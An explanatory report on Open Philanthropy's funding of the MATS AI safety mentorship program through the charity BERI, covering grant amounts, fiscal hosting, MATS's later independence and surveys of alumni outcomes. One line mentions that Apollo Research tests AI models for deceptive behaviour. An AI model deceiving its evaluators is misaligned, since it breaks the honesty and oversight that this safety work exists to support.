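# Open Philanthropy's grants to the MATS alignment research program through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

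## How MATS began and why its money went through BERI

MATS is a research program that pairs people who want to work on AI safety with established researchers, who supervise them on a project for two or three months. It began in late 2021 at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group of Stanford faculty and students who study threats to humanity's survival. The name originally stood for Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars, where "alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Much of the program's money in its first two years came from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, through a small charity called the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). The first of these grants, $195,000 in November 2021, paid for a pilot with one mentor. Larger grants followed in 2022 and 2023, and MATS has since become a charity and receives grants in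 its own name.

### What a scholar does

SERI described the pilot in a December 2021 launch post. The organizers asked discussion leaders from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course run from Cambridge, to suggest promising participants. They interviewed these people and gave them a paid six-week trial at ten hours a week. The only mentor was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Participants worked through Hubinger's reading list, then each wrote a clearer and longer version of an existing piece of research, usually a post on the Alignment Forum website. Hubinger judged the results and decided who would go on to two months of original research on problems that Hubinger had listed.

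Ryan Kidd, who took part in the pilot and now leads MATS, said on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that it "ended up being five different individuals". SERI had expected ten to fifteen posts from the trial, one from each participant, so probably no more than half of those who started it went on to the research stage.

The second round, in summer 2022, already had most of the program's current structure. In *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z (2022) announced six mentors, each of whom set their own questions for applicants. Accepted applicants would read and discuss a research agenda online for four weeks, then spend two weeks on a "research sprint" with their mentor to test the match. If the match worked, they would do eight weeks of full-time research in Berkeley. Scholars who finished would receive $22,000 ($6,000 after the sprint and $16,000 at the end),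 and the program would also pay for housing and office space. According to MATS's *Summer 2022* page, 31 people and seven mentors took part, and MATS counts this as its first full-scale program.

The program's routine has changed less than its size. For the autumn 2026 round, MATS expected mentors to spend at least an hour a week with each participant and planned seminars or workshops two or three times a week. Participants work from a shared office, and the program's research managers help them define their projects. The office may matter more than it seems, since MATS reports that alumni, years later, consider the connections they made with peers the program's largest effect on them.

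Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop ran the 2021 pilot. Kidd told Haimes that he visited Berkeley as a participant and gave the two organizers a list of recommendations, and they invited him to help run the next round. Zhang then left to set up the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, with Dan Hendrycks. Warlop stayed for a time, and Christian Smith joined. Kidd, Warlop and Smith signed the October 2022 call for the third round, *SERI MATS Program*. MATS now calls Kidd and Smith co-founders, a title that fits the organization they built up from mid-2022 better than it fits the pilot.

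### Why the organizers thought it was needed

In 2021 a newcomer could learn the basic arguments about AI risk from a reading group but had no obvious next step. SERI presented MATS as a way to go from finishing a reading group to working on alignment part-time or full-time. In the longer term, SERI hoped to build a community of mentors and students that would keep producing new researchers without outside help.

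In its April 2022 announcement, SERI said it wanted to support many different lines of work because alignment research had not settled on a method, hoping that they would not all fail together. It believed that working one-to-one with a mentor is the quickest way to learn this kind of research, and that reading alone works less well for many people. It also believed that plenty of capable people were staying out of the field because they knew nobody who could mentor them, had no peers to talk to, or could not afford the financial risk. The announcement was advertising the program and gave no figures to support these beliefs. The organizers had by then seen one cohort of about five people.

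SERI named mentor time as its limiting constraint, which complicates the case for funding, because a grant cannot directly create more experienced researchers. It can pay the living costs of scholars and the wages of staff who screen applicants, so that mentors spend their few hours on people they have picked. SERI openly preferred turning away some strong applicants to admitting weak ones. The supply of mentors would grow only later, if scholars became mentors. Speaking to Haimes several years and many cohorts afterwards, Kidd still called mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety.

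A commenter on the SERI announcement argued that the staged admissions could put off cautious applicants, because an undergraduate who gave up other summer plans might fail the two-week sprint and be left with nothing. That would conflict with the program's aim of removing barriers such as low risk tolerance. The commenter suggested several short trials with different mentors, or a guaranteed fallback project such as paid writing.

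### What BERI does, and what a fiscal host is

Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017, and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. BERI is a registered US public charity. BERI (2024) describes its main work as helping university research groups with tasks that are "difficult or impossible" through a university's own administration. In a 2022 call for new partners, BERI offered to buy equipment, food and software for such groups, keep an Uber account for their travel and hire experts for them, all without charge. It valued its support since 2017 at more than $4 million and named Stanford among the universities involved. Until sometime in 2023, BERI had only one full-time core employee.

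A fiscal host is a registered charity that receives and spends money for a project with no legal entity of its own. The arrangement usually works like this:

1. The project's leaders find a charity whose purposes cover their work, and the two agree on terms.
2. The funder awards the grant to the charity. The charity is the grantee on paper and answers for the money in law.
3. The charity holds the money in its own accounts and sets it aside for the project.
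4. The project's leaders decide what to do, whom to admit and what to buy. They send the bills to the charity, which checks them against the terms of the grant and pays.
5. The charity keeps the books and reports to the tax authorities and the funder.

A host organization lets a new program pay people within weeks, without first incorporating, applying for charitable status, opening a bank account and hiring a bookkeeper. It also helps American foundations, which can give to a registered charity with far less paperwork than to an informal group. The program loses some independence, though, because the host makes the final decision on any payment.

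Open Philanthropy called the MATS arrangement a "collaboration" between BERI and SERI and did not use the term fiscal hosting, but the known details fit the steps above. BERI was the grantee, while Hubinger and the SERI organizers chose the scholars and the research problems. In the launch post, SERI thanked "Sawyer from BERI" for help with financial logistics.

The money for MATS could also have gone through Stanford, since SERI belonged to the university, which could accept money for it. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative General Support* records a gift of $630,000 to SERI itself, so Open Philanthropy used that route at least once. The most likely reason for choosing BERI instead is practical. MATS paid stipends to people with no place at Stanford (Kidd had come from a physics doctorate in Queensland) and provided an office and housing in Berkeley, on the other side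 of San Francisco Bay. University finance offices are slow to process that kind of spending, and BERI existed to handle it.

Funders were also already supporting SERI through BERI. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists a $60,000 award from its Long-Term Future Fund for SERI "via" BERI. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration* records $333,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's first round of 2021, with BERI as the receiving charity. The second figure is somewhat uncertain, because EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* entry lists only $125,000 from that fund up to June 2022.

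In January 2022 BERI surveyed 58 people from its 14 university collaborations, and 28 replied anonymously. On average, they estimated that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have gone ahead more slowly or with more effort on their part. These are guesses by people who received a free service and chose to answer, and the averages count every respondent equally, however many projects each had. The results make it plausible that a host like BERI could get a pilot going sooner, but the anonymous replies can't show whether MATS would have started without one.

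### Open Philanthropy and its first two grants

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025; the older name is the right one for grants it made before then. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, which is why Open Philanthropy often writes in its announcements that it "recommended" a grant. Its staff find and assess a project and decide that it deserves money, and another body then makes the payment. In practice, Open Philanthropy's recommendation determined whether a grant was made. Good Ventures keeps its own public list of grants, where the first MATS award appears as *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program*, with nearly the same wording.

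Open Philanthropy began funding BERI in BERI's first year. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records a grant of $403,890 in July 2017 for BERI's core staff and its work with a research center at the University of California, Berkeley. The first grant to involve both BERI and SERI, in spring 2021, provided $210,000 for stipends in SERI's summer research fellowship, which matched students with mentors across the whole field of existential risk. Open Philanthropy named Claire Zabel as the staff member who investigated the grant. It said that she and BERI's staff had reviewed the public write-up but that she had not written it, so the published text was an agreed summary rather than her own reasoning.

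Sources date this fellowship grant to either March or May 2021. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship* entry gives an award date of May 2021. When Open Philanthropy announced its first MATS grant, it wrote that the award "follows our May 2021 support", without explaining what that support was. It almost certainly meant the fellowship grant, which had the same recipient and partner as the MATS grant. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* listing gives March 2021 instead, and Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* also refers to its "March 2021 support" for the fellowship. Open Philanthropy thus used both months for what appears to be one grant. A gap between approval and payment would explain the difference, though that is a guess.

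The MATS award consisted of three grants to BERI totaling $195,000. *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, Open Philanthropy's later announcement of funding for the second cohort, dates the award to November 2021. Open Philanthropy described MATS as "a two-month program" in which students would research alignment problems under a mentor. It filed the award under potential risks from advanced AI, whereas it had filed the fellowship under the broader heading of global catastrophic risks. It did not explain why it chose MATS, say how the total was divided among the three grants, or provide a budget.

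Divided among five scholars, $195,000 comes to $39,000 each, well above the $22,000 in stipends that the next round offered. The comparison is rough because the money may also have covered pay for everyone in the six-week trial, the office and housing that SERI provided, and the organizers' time, and some of it may have gone unspent. SERI wrote in early December that the trial had been running for six weeks, which puts its start in late October, before the month of the award. Either other money covered the first weeks, or Open Philanthropy had promised the grant before its formal date.

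The closest thing to an account of Open Philanthropy's thinking in this period comes from the recipient's side. Kidd told Haimes that its grant managers were more skeptical in the early days, that MATS was "sort of an unknown quantity" to them, and that the two sides talked a lot about which kinds of research the money should support. Kidd thought it had helped to have a doctorate and personal ties to grantmakers, formed after moving to Berkeley. Kidd was recalling this years later, and because Kidd was still a participant when the first award came through, the account probably describes the 2022 talks better than the November 2021 decision.

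## The grants through BERI in 2022 and 2023 and the reasons published for them

Open Philanthropy's second MATS award was about five times the size of its first. From April 2022 to November 2023, it recommended four awards to BERI for the program, totaling $6,125,705, or $6,320,705 including the pilot grant. It also funded the same cohorts through a second charity, AI Safety Support, so its combined funding varied much less than the BERI awards, which dropped sharply in mid-2023 and rose again within five months.

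### The four awards to BERI

In April 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended three grants to BERI totaling $1,008,127 for the 31 scholars in the second cohort. It updated the amount in January 2023, months after the summer program had ended, and did not give the earlier figure, so the total approved in April may have been different. It may have added money to cover late costs, or reduced the award because BERI had not needed all of it.

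In November 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended a single grant of $2,047,268 for the third cohort. According to MATS's *Winter 2023* page, this cohort had 58 scholars and 17 mentors. It was also the first with a Scholar Support team, whose staff coached scholars on their research and helped them when they got stuck.

In June 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended just $428,942 to BERI for the fourth cohort, although the cohort had not shrunk. Drew, Gil and colleagues (2023), in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, counted 60 scholars, ten of them remote, and 15 mentors. The scholars began training on June 5, so the formal award came at about the same time or later.

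The last and largest award came in November 2023, when Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $2,641,368. It did not name a cohort, but it also gave AI Safety Support $732,631 for the "Winter 2023-24 Program" and described each charity as the other's partner. The BERI money therefore almost certainly paid for the same round. Utilistrutil, Rocket and colleagues (2024) reported in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that this was the fifth cohort, with 63 scholars and 20 mentors. Open Philanthropy's description no longer mentioned SERI, and the program's name had become ML Alignment & Theory Scholars.

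Good Ventures lists the same dates and amounts for the two 2023 grants in its entries *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* (2023) and *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* (2023), but adds nothing about the reasons for them.

### The combined totals

AI Safety Support received money for each of the last three cohorts. For the third cohort, Open Philanthropy recommended three grants to AI Safety Support totaling $1,538,000. For the fourth, it gave three more totaling $1,240,840. The table lists these grants alongside the BERI awards.

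| Cohort | Scholars | To BERI | To AI Safety Support | Total | BERI's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second (summer 2022) | 31 | $1,008,127 | none known | $1,008,127 | 100% |
| Third (winter 2022–23) | 58 | $2,047,268 | $1,538,000 | $3,585,268 | 57% |
| Fourth (summer 2023) | 60 | $428,942 | $1,240,840 | $1,669,782 | 26% |
| Fifth (winter 2023–24) | 63 | $2,641,368 | $732,631 | $3,373,999 | 78% |
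| All four | | $6,125,705 | $3,511,471 | $9,637,176 | 64% |

The BERI awards fell by 79% between the third and fourth cohorts and then rose sixfold. The combined total fell by 53% and then doubled. The number of scholars rose slightly each time, so it does not explain the dip in the total.

Neither Open Philanthropy nor MATS explained why the money went through two charities or why the split changed. The simplest guess is that BERI and AI Safety Support shared the program's expenses, and that the split depended on which of them paid for stipends, rent or wages in a given season. If so, BERI's small share in 2023 had little to do with Open Philanthropy's opinion of it.

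Open Philanthropy did not explain the dip either. Drew and colleagues wrote that MATS was "funding-constrained" in summer 2023, which limited the number of scholars. Each mentor had named a maximum number of scholars, and MATS's leaders allocated places within those limits by how much they thought each extra scholar would add. They might give an experienced mentor a fourth scholar before giving a new mentor a first. SERI had earlier named mentor time as the limiting constraint, and MATS still did, but that summer some mentors apparently had room for scholars whom MATS could not afford. This makes it unlikely that Open Philanthropy gave less simply because MATS had plenty of money left over from the winter.

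Money was also scarcer across the field. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers said in their *April 2023* (2023) report that they had raised their standard for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available for long-term future projects. Under the new standard, they would have turned down 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. A smaller award to MATS is consistent with this shortage, but Open Philanthropy never publicly linked the two.

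The recovery in November 2023 is just as hard to explain. The fifth cohort had only three more scholars than the fourth, and utilistrutil and colleagues reported that MATS had cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour. The extra money must have gone to something other than stipends for the main program, perhaps more staff or a reserve.

Open Philanthropy also made two grants to Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, for extensions, in which selected scholars continue their research for some months after the main program. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022) records $457,380 in October 2022 for office space and operations support. The scholars had started in Berkeley and were probably from the second cohort, as the third had not yet begun its research there. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) records $245,000 in April 2023 for the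 third cohort's extension. Adding these grants would bring the total for the second cohort to $1,465,507 and for the third to $3,830,268, making the drop to the fourth slightly steeper. The table omits them because they paid for a later stage in another country and it is unclear who paid for that stage in the fourth cohort. Sixteen of the fourth cohort's 25 extension scholars worked from the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office.

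### What Open Philanthropy wrote about the grants

In both 2022 announcements of BERI awards, Open Philanthropy called MATS "an educational seminar and independent research program". It said MATS aimed to give talented scholars talks, workshops and research mentorship in AI alignment, and to connect them with the alignment researchers in Berkeley. In June 2023, it described the second aim as connecting scholars with "in-person alignment research communities" and did not name a city.

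The change to the "in-person" phrase probably reflects who drafted the text, or which charity it concerned, more than any expansion of MATS beyond Berkeley, though some scholars did go on to London. Open Philanthropy had already used the phrase for the third cohort's grants to AI Safety Support, while naming Berkeley in the BERI grant for the same cohort. It named Berkeley again in November 2023.

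The November 2023 announcement also listed governance and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) alongside alignment. Governance seems to have been mostly a plan at that point. In May 2024, after the fifth cohort, the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* still listed support for governance mentors among the changes planned for future programs. Interpretability was already well established at MATS when Open Philanthropy added it. Scholars in the third cohort had run a study group on it, and about a fifth of the fourth cohort's final projects involved it.

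With the four awards, Open Philanthropy described what the money would buy but published no argument that it was worth the price. It could have estimated, for example, how many of 60 scholars would become working researchers who would otherwise have done something else, and argued that the same money would achieve less elsewhere. It did not explain how it chose the amounts, forecast what the scholars would go on to do, or compare MATS with other programs. It also did not publish a later review of how the grants turned out.

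Open Philanthropy came closest to appraising the program when it used the word "talented", which it left out in June 2023 and put back in November, probably without meaning anything by the change. It also wrote that each award fell within its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI, which establishes only that MATS was eligible, and that each award followed an earlier one. The repeated renewals, mostly for larger sums, suggest that Open Philanthropy was satisfied with the program, though it did not say so in its published reasons.

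Open Philanthropy must have had reasons that it did not publish, and MATS seems to have known some of them. In the comments on the summer 2023 retrospective, a reader worried that MATS was neglecting speculative research. About a third of the final projects were on evaluations (tests of what AI models can or will do) or demonstrations, and another fifth were on interpretability. A member of the MATS team replied that research which "touches reality" often had the highest expected value, but added that the choice of mentors was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders". The team member said MATS largely agreed with those preferences and was looking for more funders so that it could back more speculative work. The team member did not name Open Philanthropy, which was paying at least $1.67 million for that cohort, but the reply is consistent with Kidd's memory of long talks with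 Open Philanthropy's staff about which research the money should support.

### The general case for training researchers

Open Philanthropy wrote much more about "capacity building", its term for grants meant to increase the number and skill of people working on catastrophic risks. MATS plainly fits that description, but Open Philanthropy filed all four BERI awards under AI risk, a separate program area. Up to November 2023, the only MATS money it filed under community building was the fourth cohort's grants to AI Safety Support, so two program areas paid for that cohort. *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) shows that it filed the following round under capacity building. Its general case for capacity building therefore probably resembles the thinking behind the BERI awards, but Open Philanthropy never gave it as the reason for them.

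Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* page provides only background. It gives the team's aim as increasing "the number of people who aim to prevent catastrophic events" and helping them succeed, and says the team was formerly called Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism). A later version, from 2025, puts the team's giving at more than $440 million across more than 1,270 grants, but neither version mentions MATS.

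Open Philanthropy's call for proposals, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, comes closer to explaining the grants. It lists MATS as one of three examples of training and mentorship programs that Open Philanthropy had funded, but does not assess any of them. The call offers to pay for projects that bring new people into the field, support those already there or improve public discussion of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy was still excited to fund new programs in technical alignment, but thought that training in some other areas, such as information security, might be relatively neglected. The call also mentions a 2023 workshop as a past grant, so Open Philanthropy wrote it after most of the BERI awards, and perhaps after all of them.

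The fullest argument came later still, in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026), which named MATS among the largest grantees of the capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Bergal, who was writing in a personal capacity, had joined the organization in 2021 and at first split the working week between that team and technical AI safety grants.

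Bergal starts with the "multiplier effect". Suppose a career of direct work, such as safety research, produces value V. A person who spends a small fraction e of that career persuading an equally talented friend to do the same work gives up eV and adds V, for a total of (2 − e)V, or almost twice as much. The friend may be less able, though, or might have joined anyway. If q is the friend's ability relative to the recruiter's, and p is the chance that the friend would otherwise have stayed out, the total becomes (1 − e)V + pqV. Recruiting is worthwhile whenever pq exceeds e.

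For MATS, p is the doubtful term. Its applicants already knew of the field and wanted to enter it, so many might have become researchers without the program, though later or with less skill. Drew and colleagues asked scholars in the fourth cohort to compare MATS with what they would have done that summer instead. Of the 17 who answered, nine said they would have spent the time somewhat less usefully and eight said much less usefully. These answers suggest some benefit, but they come from fewer than a third of the cohort and cover one summer, whereas the multiplier argument is about whole careers.

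The value of V is also in dispute. One commenter on Bergal's essay thought that most current alignment work was useless and that people in AI safety mainly did good in other ways, such as helping others understand the risks. On that view, a program could train alignment researchers well and still achieve little through their research. Another commenter expected that perhaps half of the people entering the field over the following year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. That objection concerns recruits in 2026 and 2027. It has much less force against the 2022 grants, because the scholars they supported had several years to contribute.

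Bergal's evidence that programs can change careers came partly from two surveys by the capacity-building team. The first predates MATS. Rose explained in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Open Philanthropy invited about 200 people in late 2020, most of them involved or interested in work on the long-term future, to say what had helped them. On one measure, organizations received about 40% of the credit and conversations or other direct contact with particular people about 30%, twice the share of books and other writing. This gives some support to the idea that personal contact, which is central to MATS, matters, but it does not test research mentoring. Rose also warned that the survey collected mainly success stories and would miss most people whom the same efforts had put off.

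MATS did appear in the responses to the second survey, in 2023. Bergal's team asked people to list the four most important influences on their careers, and six of the 329 respondents, or about 2%, listed SERI MATS. University groups were listed most often, by 82 respondents, followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, with 66. Overall, 60% of respondents listed at least one program or organization that the team was funding.

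The count of six is hard to interpret because Bergal did not report how many of the 329 respondents had been through MATS. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when only the five or so people in the pilot and the 31 in the second cohort had finished the main program. A low count was therefore to be expected even if MATS had changed most of their careers. Bergal also warned that the team had found some respondents through the organizations it was asking about, and that people may have thought first of programs funded by the survey's sponsor. The results came too late to influence either 2022 award.

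Bergal also included accounts from people whose work seemed valuable, and admitted picking them partly for effect. Marius Hobbhahn, a scholar in the third cohort, said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Open Philanthropy had paid for that cohort, so his account is the most direct published link between one of the BERI grants and a specific result. Hobbhahn also credited personal grants, advice from people in the Bay Area and later donors, any of which may have been just as necessary.

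Bergal had strong intuitions that capacity building was a better use of the money than funding research directly, but no "rigorous method" for comparing the two. The essay includes one informal comparison by someone outside the funder. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, told Bergal that Redwood and MATS took different approaches to getting more safety research done. He thought it "very unclear" which was better, but considered MATS at least competitive and said that anyone who had advised against working on it early on had been proved wrong.

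## Direct funding since 2024 and what became of the scholars

MATS left BERI at the start of 2024 and became an independent charity, MATS Research. Open Philanthropy began funding it directly that June. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy committed $23,648,000 to MATS over two years, more than twice what it had spent on the four cohorts of 2022 and 2023 combined. Most former scholars who answer MATS's surveys work in AI safety, but nobody has published a good estimate of how many would work in the field without the program.

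### Leaving BERI

MATS's *Financial Transparency*, a dated list of donations since MATS split from BERI, now describes the years before 2024 as a fiscal sponsorship by BERI. Open Philanthropy had used the vaguer term "collaboration". MATS also posts its 2023 tax return, a Form 990-N, which is the short version for charities that take in very little. The new charity therefore existed on paper in 2023, while BERI still handled the money.

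BERI sent MATS $1,000 on January 29, 2024, probably to test the bank details, and $499,000 four days later. Two payments of $500,000 followed in May and June, and a last one of $450,000 in March 2025. The payments totaled $1.95 million, presumably the money BERI still held for the program. Much of it may have come from Open Philanthropy's $2.6 million award of November 2023, but BERI could also have been holding other donors' gifts to MATS.

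### The grants from 2024 on

In May 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $2,381,609 to AI Safety Support for the sixth and seventh MATS cohorts. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records two more grants in June, totaling $3,382,029, to MATS Research for the same cohorts. The four grants total $5,763,638. Open Philanthropy first filed the June grants under AI risk and later moved them to capacity building, where the May grants already were.

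| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | Sixth and seventh cohorts |
| June 2024 | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | Sixth and seventh cohorts |
| October 2024 | AI Safety Support | $709,567 | Extension for up to ten mentors and scholars |
| Listed under 2025 | MATS Research | $2,321,550 | Research projects in the winter 2024–25 cohort |
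| May 2025 | MATS Research | $23,648,000 | General support over two years |
| All five | | $32,442,755 | |

The October 2024 entry comes from Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2026), a database copy of Open Philanthropy's record.

AI Safety Support kept receiving money after MATS had its own bank account, most likely because it paid the stipends. In the fifth cohort, according to utilistrutil and colleagues, MATS covered office space, housing, travel and computing, while AI Safety Support made grants to the scholars. The $732,631 that AI Safety Support received for that cohort is consistent with this explanation. At $30 an hour and 40 hours a week, stipends for 63 scholars would cost $75,600 a week, so the money would have lasted just under ten weeks, about the length of the program.

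MATS's list of donations shows $3,000,000 from Open Philanthropy on June 11, 2024 and $382,029 on November 15, which add up to the June award. Open Philanthropy either approved the smaller grant later and added it to the June record, or approved both in June and paid the smaller one later.

A further $660,000 arrived on December 30, 2024, just before or during the winter cohort. Given that timing, it may be one of the two grants that make up the $2,321,550 for research projects. The other grant would then have been $1,661,550, but no payment of that size appears in the list, and no two payments add up to $2,321,550. Since the match is unconfirmed, adding the $660,000 to the table as a separate grant would risk counting it twice.

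The table is probably incomplete. MATS lists about $24.1 million from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures in 2024 and 2025, but the three grants to MATS Research would account for only $17.5 million of that if half of the general support had been paid by then. Open Philanthropy may have made other grants or paid part of the second year's money early.

### What general support changed

The general support grant averages $11,824,000 a year. MATS received $11,823,980 on July 23, 2025, which is half the grant minus $20, presumably a bank fee.

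A grant for one cohort pays for a specific round of the program. When the round ends, the charity has to apply again, so it can't safely sign a long lease or promise staff jobs that outlast its funding. The organization can spend general support on any part of its charitable work, including salaries, later cohorts or a reserve. In giving general support, the funder judges the organization as a whole and gives up most of its say over individual rounds.

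Utilistrutil and colleagues wrote that the number of scholars in a MATS round depended on its funding, which was "somewhat determined by funders' enthusiasm for the mentors in that program". MATS also preferred to spend what it had on one more scholar rather than save it for the next round. With two years of money promised, it could now choose mentors without checking whether a funder liked that round's list, though it would still need to satisfy the funder by 2027.

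MATS also became more dependent on one funder, though a team member had said in 2023 that the program was looking for other large donors. About 96% of the roughly $20.9 million in cash that MATS lists for 2025 came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving by the end of the year) and Good Ventures.

MATS lists no cash donations for 2026. Its only entry for the year is access to ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, which OpenAI donated in March and MATS valued at $120,000. The second half of the general support would normally have arrived by now, so the list is probably out of date.

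### The program's present size

The summer 2026 program had 120 fellows (MATS's current term for scholars) and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page. That is almost twice as many scholars and five times as many mentors as in the fifth cohort. Mentors often share a group of fellows, so the nearly equal numbers do not mean that mentoring was one-to-one.

MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. In 2026 it added its first autumn cohort as part of a move to three programs a year. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page lists the dates as September 28 to December 4, with fellows in Berkeley and London. Fellows could apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS had accepted about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts. The autumn program also added tracks in biosecurity and in founding new organizations, both well outside the alignment theory covered in the 2021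 pilot.

The next round starts on January 19, 2027 and lasts 12 weeks. MATS is offering $6,400 a month, up from $5,000 in the autumn, and a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month for technical work. A summer round will run from June 1 to August 20.

Admission has become much harder. In winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants. For summer 2026, it made offers to about 120 of about 2,200 applicants, or roughly 5%, according to its review of the selection process (MATS 2026).

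### Where the alumni went

MATS's fullest account of its results is the *Alumni Impact Analysis* of 2024. MATS surveyed people from its first four programs, the last of which ended in September 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were employed or interning in alignment or the related field of AI control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. That makes 78% in the field, though "independently" could mean anything from a funded project to unpaid work between jobs. One respondent was working on making AI more capable. MATS first reported five such people, then corrected the list to three, two of whom had replied too late to be included in the statistics.

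The other 54% of alumni did not reply, so the true share working in AI safety could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of them did, to about 90%, if all of them did. It is probably closer to 78% than to either extreme, but people who left the field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

Among those who replied, 68% had published alignment research during or since MATS, most often as a post on LessWrong. About 54% had applied for a job and got past the first interview. Through the program, 63% had met a research collaborator. Peers were a large part of the program's value for 82%, and 72% said the same of mentorship.

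A few people described harm. One came away feeling out of place in the AI safety community and lost interest for a while. Another probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

Since then MATS has mostly published headline figures. In 2025 it reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active start-ups in the field. Its website now gives 75% for everyone who graduated before 2026. MATS doesn't explain how it calculated either figure or say how many alumni it could trace. The drop may only reflect the newer graduates, some of whom have had a year or less to find work.

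A survey in the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 replies, but MATS warned that they came mainly from engaged and successful alumni. The results are also hard to use. Among people whose latest round was the extension after the eighth cohort, the published table lists 94% at AI safety organizations and 100% at leading AI companies, so the categories must overlap heavily. The accompanying text gives a lower range for safety organizations, 50% to over 80%. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 people named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The written summary ranks skill below connections and credentials, but that is true only if one adds several of the other answers together.

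At the end of the fifth cohort, mentors rated 56 scholars and thought 77% of them could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year. Ten people from that cohort and its extension answered the 2025 survey, and seven had a paper at a top conference. This is consistent with the forecast but can't confirm it, because the ten were self-selected from a group of 63 and the seven were not necessarily first authors.

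### What would have happened anyway

The effect of MATS is the share of scholars who work in AI safety after the program minus the share of the same people who would have worked in it without the program. The surveys estimate only the first share. If that share is 78%, MATS brought 18 of every 100 scholars into the field if the second share is 60%, or 58 if it is 20%.

Selection raises B, since MATS picks people with strong technical records who already want to work in the field. When the fifth cohort arrived, MATS asked them what they would most likely have done that winter instead. Of those scholars, 24% said they would have done independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% alignment research with a mentor, 21% work at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% classes. These answers are more useful than most because scholars gave them before the program could influence their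 view of it. But like the fourth cohort's answers, they cover one season rather than a career.

MATS reported that 78% of respondents to its 2024 alumni survey said their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. It did not report the two answers separately, although they mean very different things. In the survey, 30% also said they would have joined without a stipend.

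Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, took that last figure as a warning sign, because people willing to do research unpaid are the ones most likely to have entered the field anyway. The results MATS attributes to its training may therefore reflect whom it selects. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 training programs and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. MATS was among the most open of the 17.

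A second, harder question is whether MATS graduates take jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled. If they do, the graduates' careers have changed but the field has gained little. Only employers could answer that, and none of the programs had published anything on it. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traced more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships through LinkedIn, but it could not answer either question because it shows only where people ended up, and covers only those who had listed their fellowship online.

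Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed, a method called regression discontinuity. The estimate is the average outcome just above the cutoff score minus the average just below it. People on either side should be nearly alike, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff is probably due to the program. The outcome could be full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the decision, which researchers can often look up without a survey.

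MATS's own review gives some support to the idea that narrowly rejected applicants resemble those who got in. Application data explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort, and a coding test that helped people get admitted did not predict their ratings. But mentors rated only the people MATS had accepted, who were already much alike, which weakens this evidence. Applicants' scores did separate weak applicants from strong ones across the full pool.

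The small sample is the bigger obstacle. For summer 2026, MATS made offers to 120 people and waitlisted about 63. If about 70% of all these applicants end up in the field, comparing the two groups would reliably detect only an effect of about 20 percentage points or more, and using only people near the cutoff would weaken the test. Rejected applicants can also reapply, now three times a year, or join another fellowship. Thomas-Walters suggested pooling several programs, which would enlarge the sample but make the results less specific to MATS.

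Some commenters objected that a program's value might come mostly from its few best participants, whom this design would miss. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible for getting a job, but less so for founding an organization, where meeting the right collaborator at the right time may matter more.

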